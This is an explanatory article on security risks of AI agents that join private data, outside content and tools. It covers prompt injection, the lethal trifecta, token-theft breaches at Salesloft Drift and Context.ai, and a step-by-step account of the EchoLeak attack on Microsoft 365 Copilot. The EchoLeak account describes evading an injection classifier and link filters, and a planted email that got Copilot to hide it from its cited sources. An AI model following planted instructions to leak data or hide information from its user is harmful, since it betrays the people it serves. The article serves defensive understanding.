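# Security risks of AI agents that concentrate data, and whether manipulating their decisions corrupts their behaviour

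## How an AI agent reads, decides and acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it read data and take actions as well as write text. Companies give agents access to mailboxes, document stores, customer records and source code because much office work is moving information between such systems. This gives one program private data, text from outsiders and the power to act. Security researchers therefore want to know how much an attacker can reach through a single agent, and whether an attacker who controls part of what the agent reads can change how it behaves, for one action or for longer.

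An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its context is all the text the model reads before its next step: instructions, the user's request, tool results and its own earlier output. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than its principal could have written.

In this invented example, an office assistant works for an account manager at a mid-sized company. It is connected to her email, the company's shared files, her calendar, the customer database, a code repository and the web. Some of what it receives through these connections is untrusted content, because anyone who knows her address can email her and anyone can publish a web page.

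### One turn of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The office assistant would work in much the same way. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, assembles the text sent to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to find the latest message from a client called Harlow, compare it with Harlow's contract and put a meeting in her calendar. The harness adds her request to a prompt that already holds the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. Software converts this prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates further tokens from them. These form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case a search of the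 mailbox. The harness runs the search, appends Harlow's email to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next output is a tool call for the contract, which the harness also fetches and appends. After a third call creates the calendar entry, the model generates a final answer for the manager, and the turn ends.

The prompt grows with each step. In Codex, each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, which saves computation, and every new message is sent with the history of earlier turns. A sentence from Harlow's email that enters the context at the second step is therefore still there at the twentieth, and Bolin notes that one turn could run to hundreds of tool calls. The prompt can't exceed the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items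 that represents what has happened so far. Early versions used a written summary. The current version includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. An email may therefore still influence the agent after its exact words are no longer in the context.

Many current models generate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Codex feeds this reasoning back to the model along with the tool result, so it becomes part of the input to the next step.

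No separate component checks whether a requested action is what the manager wanted, unless a developer builds one. The harness can refuse a call or ask her first, and Codex has settings for this. But the model chooses which call to request through the same token generation that produces everything else it writes.

### Connectors, access tokens and memory

A connector lets an agent read from or write to a service such as email, files or a customer database. Developers used to build a separate connector for every tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, replaces these with what the Agentic AI Foundation calls "one shared contract". SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. Under MCP, each service sits behind a server, a program that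 lists tools with a name and a plain-language description for each. The agent then works out from the prompt which servers and which of their features to use, according to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026).

Bolin writes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. Bolin also explains that the sandbox in Codex, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can touch, covers only the agent's own command-line tool. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A company that relies on its office assistant's sandbox may find that it does not cover the customer database.

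The assistant reaches the manager's accounts with access tokens, digital keys that let software use a person's account without the password. These are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), an authorisation server interacts with the user where necessary and issues the access token. The MCP client, which is the agent's side of the connection, presents the token with its requests, and the MCP server accepts it. An earlier revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), made this procedure optional, so a server could conform to the standard without requiring a token.

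Agents also tend to hold their access for longer than older software did. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) notes that traditional authorisation often assumed short interactions between a user and an application, whereas an agent's task may span several systems and continue long after the user's last message. The July 2026 revision therefore explains how a client can request refresh tokens, which renew access without a new login. It also covers "step-up" authorisation, in which an agent asks for further permissions during a task. It advises clients to keep the permissions they have already requested when they ask for more, so permissions can accumulate over a long task.

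An access token shows that the assistant may act for the manager, but not that she wanted a particular email sent. If a paragraph in a supplier's document leads the model to request a call, the harness sends it with the same valid token it would use for a call she had asked for, so the mail server cannot distinguish the two.

Memory is the remaining source of context. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists four kinds: the active conversation, a short-term store that serves one session, a long-term store that persists between sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. The assistant might save a note in the long-term store that Harlow prefers afternoon meetings, and weeks later the harness would retrieve it and add it to the context of a new conversation. Unless the developer has set up notes to include their source, the note won't show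 whether the manager, Harlow or a web page supplied the information.

### Why instructions and data form one stream

The model receives the developer's instructions, the manager's request, the tool descriptions, the emails and the retrieved notes as a single sequence of tokens, which it continues. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing instructions in text that the model will process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes without a surname, writes that nothing inside a language model distinguishes data from instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

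His title makes a comparison with an older flaw, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's text from a web form directly into a command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a further command can end the text field early, and the database then runs the added command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database engine treats that text as a value even if it looks like a command. This works because SQL has a formal syntax that determines where a command stops and a value begins.

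English has no such syntax. "Please send me the revised price list" is data if the manager has asked for a summary of Harlow's email, but a legitimate instruction if she has asked the assistant to deal with Harlow's requests. How the assistant should treat the sentence depends on who wrote it and what the manager authorised, and the wording alone doesn't establish either.

Developers looked for an equivalent of the placeholder early on. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2022), wished for a programming interface with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that text in the input field could still take it over, because the model had no fixed rule for treating the two fields differently. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that the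 fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

Current systems attach role labels instead. In the interface that Codex uses, each item in the initial prompt has the role of system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority. Developers train models to give more weight to the higher roles. This helps, but the labels are still tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and following the priority order is a learned tendency. Willison, writing about later experiments, reports that models infer a passage's role partly from its style. Chu observes that tool results typically enter the context with no explicit mark of how far to trust them. Even a label identifying a passage as output from the email tool doesn't show whether a colleague or a stranger wrote it.

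David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, as SQL injection does. He argues that detectors, training and markers around data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. On this view, the designer of the office assistant should assume that the trick will sometimes work and ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

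David C argues from how the models work, and his argument is about what can be guaranteed. It doesn't establish how often a particular model will follow a planted instruction. Two models with the same architecture could do so one time in three and one time in ten thousand, and only tests can show the difference. His argument also doesn't rule out firm controls outside the model, in ordinary code that decides which actions may run, and he recommends them.

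### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, was told to translate a passage but followed an instruction inside it instead. It did so even when the prompt warned that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. The next day Willison proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, although at least one Twitter user had used the phrase that May. Within days a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people made it reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

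These were cases of direct injection, in which the attacker types directly into the system and overrides the developer's instructions. Since the early bots held little private data and could do little except write, the usual result was embarrassment.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues, February 2023) showed that an attacker can steer an application without being its user. An outsider with no access to the system plants instructions in material the application is likely to retrieve, a technique the researchers called indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own. The planted text could alter what an application did and control whether and how it called other services. The models they attacked are no longer current, but an agent that retrieves an outsider's text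 is still exposed to this kind of attack.

An attack on the office assistant needs only an ordinary task. In an example from Mint, a user asks an agent to summarise a long external document, cross-reference it with private files and email the summary to a team. The document contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, and the agent already has every permission it needs to do so. The article says the model is likely to comply, though this depends a good deal on the model and the defences around it.

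Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* defines it as inducing a model to override its safety behaviour and produce output that it is meant to withhold. An employee who coaxes the office assistant into explaining how to manufacture a drug has jailbroken it. Willison (2024) distinguishes the two, and his later essay *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* links prompt injection to the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. The categories can overlap, since a planted instruction may also try to break a safety rule. But training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not by itself protect it from injection. Emailing a customer list is harmless when the manager asks for it, so a model that looks only at the content of a request has no reason to refuse when an attacker plants the same instruction.

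### What an attack can damage

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity, in its usual sense, means that nobody changes the data without permission. Behavioural integrity means that an agent keeps doing what its principals authorised even when outsiders control part of what it reads.

If planted text makes the office assistant send the customer list to a competitor, it breaches confidentiality, and if it makes the assistant change Harlow's renewal price in the database, it breaches data integrity. Behavioural integrity fails in both cases. It can also fail without a leak or an altered record, as when a web page gets the assistant to recommend a supplier that the manager's own criteria would have ruled out. Confidentiality can also be lost without any change in the agent's behaviour, as when a thief copies an access token and uses it to read the manager's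 mail.

An agent usually has more than one principal, and their wishes can conflict. Chu gives the typical order of authority as the developer, then the operator (here the company that deploys the assistant), then the user, and last the environment, which is everything the agent reads through its tools. Chu says most implementations in effect treat text from the environment as highly trusted, and the survey attributes every attack on tool use in its 116 papers to this inversion. One person classified all the papers without an independent check, so this finding calls for some caution. The order of authority is useful for judging an agent's conduct. When the manager asks for a summary of Harlow's email and the email contains a request for the customer list, behavioural integrity requires the assistant to report the request without acting on it.

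## How joining data and permissions in one agent enlarges the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to influence it or take something from it. An agent that joins many services enlarges this surface in two ways. First, an outsider whose text the model reads gains new routes to private data, because the model can also fetch that data and send it elsewhere. Second, the company that supplies the agent accumulates its customers' access tokens, and a thief who steals these can read the customers' accounts without manipulating a model.

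### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content to have the agent fetch the private data and use one of its tools to send it somewhere the attacker can read. Security researchers call this last step exfiltration.

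More tools can send data out than people tend to notice. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request. Stolen text can leak through the address of a requested image, or through a link that the agent shows its user, if the user clicks it. The office assistant may therefore still be able to leak data after a developer removes its permission to send email.

A single connector can give an agent all the access an attacker needs to steal private data. The official MCP server from GitHub, a service that stores source code, could read issues (reports and requests that outsiders can file on a public project), read the user's private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code). An attacker could place an instruction in a public issue and receive the private material in a pull request.

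Willison listed fourteen other cases he had seen between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. In the weeks before he wrote, researchers had also reported the exploit against GitLab's Duo chatbot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the flaw became known as EchoLeak. Suppliers fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route that carried stolen data to the attacker. The model could still follow planted instructions.

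This repair works when one supplier controls the whole product. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and adding a new connector may reopen a route for leaking data that another supplier had closed. By September 2026, Willison had filed 30 posts under the "lethal-trifecta" label. One writer's posts can't measure how common these attacks are, but they show that the pattern has continued despite individual repairs.

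The trifecta is a test for leaks, but an agent can do damage without leaking anything. For example, changing Harlow's renewal price requires only untrusted content and permission to change a record. For this reason, Meta's later "Rule of Two", a guideline on which capabilities an agent may combine, puts changing data in the same category as outside communication.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists described the underlying problem long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

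Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no authority to open that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and let the compiler open it. The compiler then wrote over the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some people had legitimate access to that too. Banning the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler specify whether it was using the customer's authority or its own. But some applications soon needed more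 than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access. The rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators.

Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters" and can't keep one's authority apart from the other's. He recommends capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file. Someone who holds no capability for the billing records can't direct the compiler to them.

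The office assistant is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier can't open the company's customer list, but he can email the assistant and mention the list, and the assistant has a token that opens it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) makes this comparison and proposes capabilities for agents too. They are harder to apply to an agent because its tool calls don't show whose request prompted them. Tymshare's programmers knew which part of the compiler wrote the statistics and which part wrote the customer's output, so they could in principle give each the right authority. For an agent, capabilities can help only if some component outside the model tracks who asked for what.

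Hardy also explains that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, but became wrong when the operators later added the licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Each new connector can make an assistant's existing ones unsafe in the same way. An assistant that only summarises web pages has nothing private to leak, but it does once someone connects it to a mailbox, even though nobody has changed the part that reads web pages.

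### Counting the routes

A small calculation illustrates how quickly the combinations grow, using the invented office assistant and assumptions about what each of its six connectors allows.

| Connector | Outsiders can write to it | Holds private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar | Yes, through invitations | Yes | Yes, through invitations |
| Company files | No | Yes | No |
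| Customer database | Yes, through enquiry forms | Yes | No |
| Code repository | No | Yes | No |
| Web | Yes | No | Yes, through web requests |

A route consists of one place where an outsider's text can enter, one store of private data and one way to send data out. A single assistant with all six connectors has 4 entry points, 5 stores and 3 ways out, which makes 60 routes. For example, text in a form entry in the customer database could lead the assistant to read the source code and send it out in a web request.

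Suppose the company instead uses six assistants, each confined to one connector and unable to pass text to the others. The email assistant has one route, because an outsider can email it, and it can read the mailbox and send a reply. The calendar assistant also has one. The other four each lack at least one of the necessary capabilities, so there are two routes in total.

The number of routes is a product, so a new connector adds more routes to a large agent than to a small one. If the company adds a chat service that admits outside guests, holds private conversations and can send messages to those guests, the single assistant goes from 60 routes to 5 × 6 × 4 = 120, while the separate assistants go from two routes to three. Removing a connector from a large agent likewise removes many routes. Without the web, the original assistant has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 routes, and without any way to send data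 out it has none.

But complete separation would defeat the purpose of the assistant. To arrange the meeting with Harlow, it needs the manager's email, the company files and the calendar. If the manager used an isolated assistant for each, she would have to copy text between them herself, which is the work she wanted to hand over. An assistant with only those three connectors has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 routes. The other 48 routes come from connectors that this task doesn't use.

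The number of routes measures how many combinations a designer has to block or test, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. A model that refuses almost every planted instruction makes all sixty routes difficult to use, while a company with only two routes can still suffer a serious leak if its model is easy to redirect. GitHub's MCP server would count as a single route by this method, and it was enough for the exploit. Some routes are also easier for an attacker to use than others. Anyone who knows the manager's address can email her assistant today, whereas an entry in an enquiry form has no effect until the assistant reads that record.

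### Salesloft Drift

Two breaches show how the theft of access tokens proceeds, and in both the affected companies have published their own accounts.

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens for the customer databases, mailboxes and other services that these companies had connected to Drift. Salesloft had obtained the tokens through OAuth, the standard way for one application to get permission to use an account in another. CyberScoop reported that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools.

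Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the sequence of events established by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing platform, and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used these tokens to export data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which many companies use as their customer database.

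The intruder appears to have wanted more credentials. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that the intruder searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Salesloft at first told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the incident didn't affect them. On 28 August Google widened the warning because the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and, on 9 August, had used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. It added that the intruder could not have used the stolen tokens to reach Workspace accounts not connected to Drift.

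*The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (Cloudflare, 2025) is a victim's account of the breach. Cloudflare, which provides security and network services to websites, used Drift to let visitors to its own website contact it. The stolen credential for this modest service also gave access to the support cases Cloudflare kept in Salesforce. On 12 August the intruder logged in and listed the types of record in the database. Over the next two days the intruder studied its structure, counted accounts and users, and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from other logs.

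Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, so a breach at a chat supplier exposed keys belonging to customers of Cloudflare, which used that supplier. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens, which let programs use its services, in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

Estimates of the theft's scale depend on what is counted. Google's Austin Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that his group knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", according to The Hacker News (2025). Larsen's figure covers organisations that the theft may have affected, not just those with confirmed data losses. Cloudflare put the number of affected organisations in the hundreds.

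The thieves' identity is less certain than their method. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that members of a Telegram channel had repeatedly claimed responsibility without giving details to prove it. Larsen saw no compelling evidence tying the theft to the extortion group ShinyHunters or any other known group. In early September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why the company kept OAuth tokens in that cloud environment. Mandiant wrote in its closing summary that the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, but did not explain how the intruder got those tokens.

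### From Context.ai to Vercel

The second breach involves a product designed for agents from the start. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the company released its AI Office Suite to consumers in June 2025. Users could have AI agents build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. They could also let the agents act in their other applications, which required giving the agents tokens for those applications.

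In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. In April it learned that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. One of those users worked at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but the employee had signed up with a company account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai writes that Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed such a broad grant.

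According to Vercel's incident bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. There the intruder read customers' environment variables, the settings that a program loads when it runs, which often include passwords and keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value back later, but the intruder decrypted variables without that marking.

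Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. It also worked with GitHub, Microsoft and two other organisations to check the software packages it publishes for other developers, and found no tampering. A malicious change to a popular package could have reached far more people than the customers whose variables the intruder read.

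Vercel and Context.ai agree that the intruder went from Context.ai to the employee's Workspace account, though Context.ai says only that the intruder "appears" to have used a stolen token. Neither company explains in detail how the intruder got from there to control of the Vercel account. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that a seller using the ShinyHunters name claimed responsibility and asked $2 million for the data, but the asking price doesn't establish what the seller held. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to an infection at Context.ai in about February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, a type of malware, though neither Vercel's nor Context.ai's bulletin mentions this infection.

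### How much of this AI tools add

These breaches resemble earlier supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder compromises a supplier to reach its customers. *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, by the security company Wiz, calls the Vercel case a "double supply chain attack" because the intruder went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach its customers. Arcade's *Vercel ContextAI and the OAuth hoarding problem* argues that a supplier stored powerful keys badly, as suppliers have done for decades, and that the failure had nothing to do with prompt injection, a fault in a language model or a flaw in MCP. Arcade is a vendor with a commercial interest in how agents store their tokens, but the published accounts support it on this point, since neither Salesloft nor Context.ai describes any manipulation of a model.

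The objection is strongest for Drift. If Cloudflare had used an ordinary contact form with the same access to Salesforce, anyone who stole the form's token could have exported the same support cases. Sales software was already collecting tokens for customer databases before it was called an agent. The Drift case shows how dangerous a store of tokens can be, but it is weak evidence that AI tools make the danger worse.

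Context.ai's product is better evidence, because the company needed the tokens to let its agents act across other applications. The developer of a calendar plug-in can request only the permissions its functions need, but the developer of a general-purpose agent can't predict what users will ask it to do. Frequent permission requests also make an agent tiresome to use. Both favour granting broad access at the start, although step-up authorisation can avoid this by letting an agent begin with little access and request more as needed.

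An AI tool can also enter a company through a single sign-up, which is how Vercel became connected to Context.ai without a contract between the two companies. Employees have long installed unapproved software in this way, and administrators can restrict which applications may connect to company accounts. But an assistant that works across someone's mail and documents needs access to them to be useful, so an employee who tries one out of curiosity has a reason to grant it wide access on the first day. Context.ai closed its consumer product less than a year after launching it, but by then it had collected tokens that were useful to attackers.

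With agents, an outsider can also misuse the same access through prompt injection, without obtaining the token. The defences against token theft and prompt injection hardly overlap. A model that ignored every planted instruction would not have protected Drift's customers, because the intruder never needed the model. Short-lived tokens might have reduced the time available to the intruder, but they do little against prompt injection, because the agent is using a valid token during the attack.

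Two breaches can't show whether suppliers of AI tools hold more tokens, or broader ones, than other software companies do.

### Whittaker's criticism of system-wide access

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued against agents with access to everything on a device at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025 (Digital Watch, *Delegated decisions, amplified risks*, 2025). Her example is an agent that books a restaurant for a group of friends. It needs the user's calendar to find a free evening, a browser to find the restaurant, a credit card to make the booking, and the contact list and messages to tell the friends.

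Phones and computers normally keep applications apart, so Signal can't read the user's calendar and other applications can't read Signal's messages. Whittaker compares this separation to the "blood-brain barrier", which keeps harmful substances in the blood out of the brain. If a company builds an agent into the operating system and gives it access to every application, a weakness in the agent exposes all of them. She warns that pooled data can become a "honeypot", a tempting target for thieves, and that agents open "a fractal number of attack surfaces".

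Whittaker's concern is especially relevant to Signal, which encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. The recipient's phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and an agent with access to the phone can read it at that point. In an earlier interview, quoted in TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, she said such an agent would probably read this data "in the clear", because there is no way to do the work on encrypted data. She raised the point again in a later interview, covered in CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*. Encryption still protects messages from interception in transit, but not from software that the user has allowed to read the screen or the message store.

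Whittaker describes the access that agents need as close to "root" access, the deepest level of permission on a computer. She told her audience in Geneva that she was using the word loosely and that not every agent has such access. The office assistant doesn't have it, since it holds a separate token for each service and its developer can limit each one. Booking a restaurant doesn't require full access to a calendar either. A well-designed tool could tell the agent which evenings are free without revealing the user's other plans, and could send one message to chosen friends without opening old conversations. Her example shows how much access a convenient design would take, which is often more than the task needs.

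She accepted much of this. Her interviewer, Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, asked whether she objected to agents themselves or to how companies build them, and she eventually answered that it was "an implementation concern". She also argued that agents were partly a marketing effort by companies that needed a profitable use for expensive models, which would give them a reason to release products before securing them. She asked for open versions that security researchers can examine, and for formal verification (a mathematical proof that software meets its specification) of components that governments and armed forces rely on.

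Whittaker's most specific demand is that developers should be able to keep agents out of their applications. Signal has an interest in this because people use it for privacy. Companies with commercial motives do too. She gave the example of Spotify, which doesn't want other companies' agents to collect the listening data it uses to sell advertising. An opt-out can therefore protect a user's secrets, a company's market position or both. For the office assistant, an opt-out would work like removing one store of private data. If the company files were closed to the agent, the number of routes would fall from 60 to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48, and an attacker could not reach those files through the assistant, whatever he did through the remaining connectors.

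### The case for one central point

The opposing view is that access spread over many tools is hard to see and withdraw. A company with one agent can record the agent's actions in one place, maintain one set of rules and cut one connection in an emergency. If a company uses six assistants from six suppliers, its security staff have to piece together six sets of logs and may not know about every assistant in use.

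The response to the Drift breach gives this view some support. For customers connected through OAuth, Salesloft invalidated all the affected tokens by changing the keys it managed centrally. Customers who managed their own connections with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves, in each outside service. Central management also offered a simple way to spot misuse. Drift's legitimate traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, so Salesloft told its partners to treat a successful connection from anywhere else as suspect. In the Vercel case, administrators at other companies could search their systems for the one application identifier that Vercel published.

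Cloudflare warns that companies can struggle to record traffic between two outside services, such as Drift and Salesforce, because it doesn't pass through their own systems. When responding to the incident, Cloudflare disconnected every outside integration from Salesforce, then restored them one at a time with new credentials and stricter controls. A single checkpoint that already recorded this traffic would have made the investigation easier.

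But these controls were used late. Salesloft revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, three days after the intruder finished copying Cloudflare's support cases. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August. The rule about known addresses could have exposed the intruder at the first login if someone had been enforcing it. Central control helped Salesloft end the intruder's access quickly once it knew of the theft, but the central store of tokens had also allowed one intruder to reach so many organisations.

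Much of this disagreement depends on what a company centralises. It can send all of its agents' requests through one checkpoint that logs them, applies rules and can block them, while each agent still has access to only a few services. The manager's assistant could then work with her email, calendar and files, a separate assistant could look after the code repository, and the security staff would see the activity of both in one log. The company would get the benefits of central policing without giving one model access to everything. The checkpoint itself needs careful protection, because if it stores every agent's tokens, a thief who breaks into it gains the same reach the intruder gained at Drift.

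Storing many customers' tokens together also lets a single break-in expose them all, as happened at Salesloft, which held tokens for hundreds of organisations. Context.ai now sells an enterprise product that runs inside each customer's own environment, and it says the incident did not affect those installations. If each customer also keeps its own tokens there, an intruder has to break into each environment separately. The sixty routes inside a single company would remain, so an outsider's email and the customer list could still reach the same model.

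## How planted text makes an agent leak data or act for an attacker

To exploit a route from an outsider's email to the customer list, an attacker has to get the agent to follow it. An indirect prompt injection must pass five stages to do this: the attacker plants the text, the agent retrieves it, the model treats it as an instruction, the model produces a tool call or other output that serves the attacker, and data leaves or an action takes effect. The attack fails if any stage fails.

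### Where the chain can break

Suppose a dishonest supplier wants the customer list that the office assistant can read. He starts by emailing the manager. The message contains ordinary prose and no malware, so her company's spam filter is unlikely to stop it. The company could refuse mail from strangers, but that is impractical for most businesses. It could also strip hidden text from messages before the assistant reads them, but that helps only if the supplier's message contains hidden text.

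The assistant then has to retrieve the message. If the manager asks for a summary of today's mail, the assistant retrieves it along with everything else. If she asks about Harlow's contract, the assistant searches for related passages, and the supplier's message reaches the model only if the search ranks it highly enough. The sender doesn't know what she will ask or when. A developer can stop the attack at this step by excluding outside mail from any search that also covers internal files.

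At the third stage, the model has both the supplier's sentence and the manager's request in its context, and the attack continues only if the model acts on the supplier's sentence. Training and filters are meant to prevent this, but how well they work varies a good deal between models. Even if the model accepts the instruction, the attack may still fail at the fourth stage because the model calls the wrong tool, leaves out the data, or triggers a rule that makes the harness ask the manager first.

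In the last stage, the request containing the data has to reach the supplier. If the company's network lets the assistant contact only approved addresses, the leak can fail even though the supplier has manipulated the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of passing the stages, each given success at the one before, are 90%, 30%, 10%, 80% and 50%. The whole attack then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 1.1%. But sending more emails takes little effort. If the supplier sends 100 and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.0108)¹⁰⁰, or about 66%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one message will probably catch its copies. An attacker who varies the wording still gets some of the benefit of repetition.

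### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, built an attack that passed all five stages in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft provides with its office software. Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chats. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the attack in *EchoLeak*, using public material and without reproducing the attack.

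Anyone could plant the text by sending one email. To get Copilot to retrieve it, Ravia's team wrote a long email covering many subjects that employees commonly ask about. Search systems of this kind usually divide a long text into chunks and compare each chunk with the question, so an email on many subjects matches more questions than an email on one. Microsoft hasn't published how Copilot's search works, and the team assumed it works this way. In their demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

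Microsoft had a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them from the model. The researchers got past it with an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI or Copilot. Ravia argues that such emails are inherently hard to detect, because people often send each other instructions at work, and that good examples for training a classifier are scarce.

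Copilot couldn't send email, so the attack used Copilot's answer to the employee instead. The planted text led the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Microsoft's software removed external links from answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them. The researchers wrote the link in a less common notation, so the software left it in place.

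This version still required the employee to click the link. The researchers removed that step by presenting the address as an image, because browsers fetch images automatically. The browser would load material only from sites listed in the page's content security policy. The list excluded the attacker's server but included Microsoft's own services, and one of these, part of the chat product Teams, would fetch any address passed to it. The browser sent the attacker's address to Teams, which fetched it and so delivered the data it contained to the attacker's server.

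The email also gave Copilot a false compliance reason not to mention it, so Copilot left the email out of its cited sources. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image or link.

Security researchers call an attack like this "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message. An attacker could steal anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the documents fetched for the answer, so the value of the stolen data would have depended partly on what the employee had asked about.

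Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes the flaw as fully mitigated, with no action required from customers, and lists it as not exploited. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Neither account explains how Microsoft checked. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

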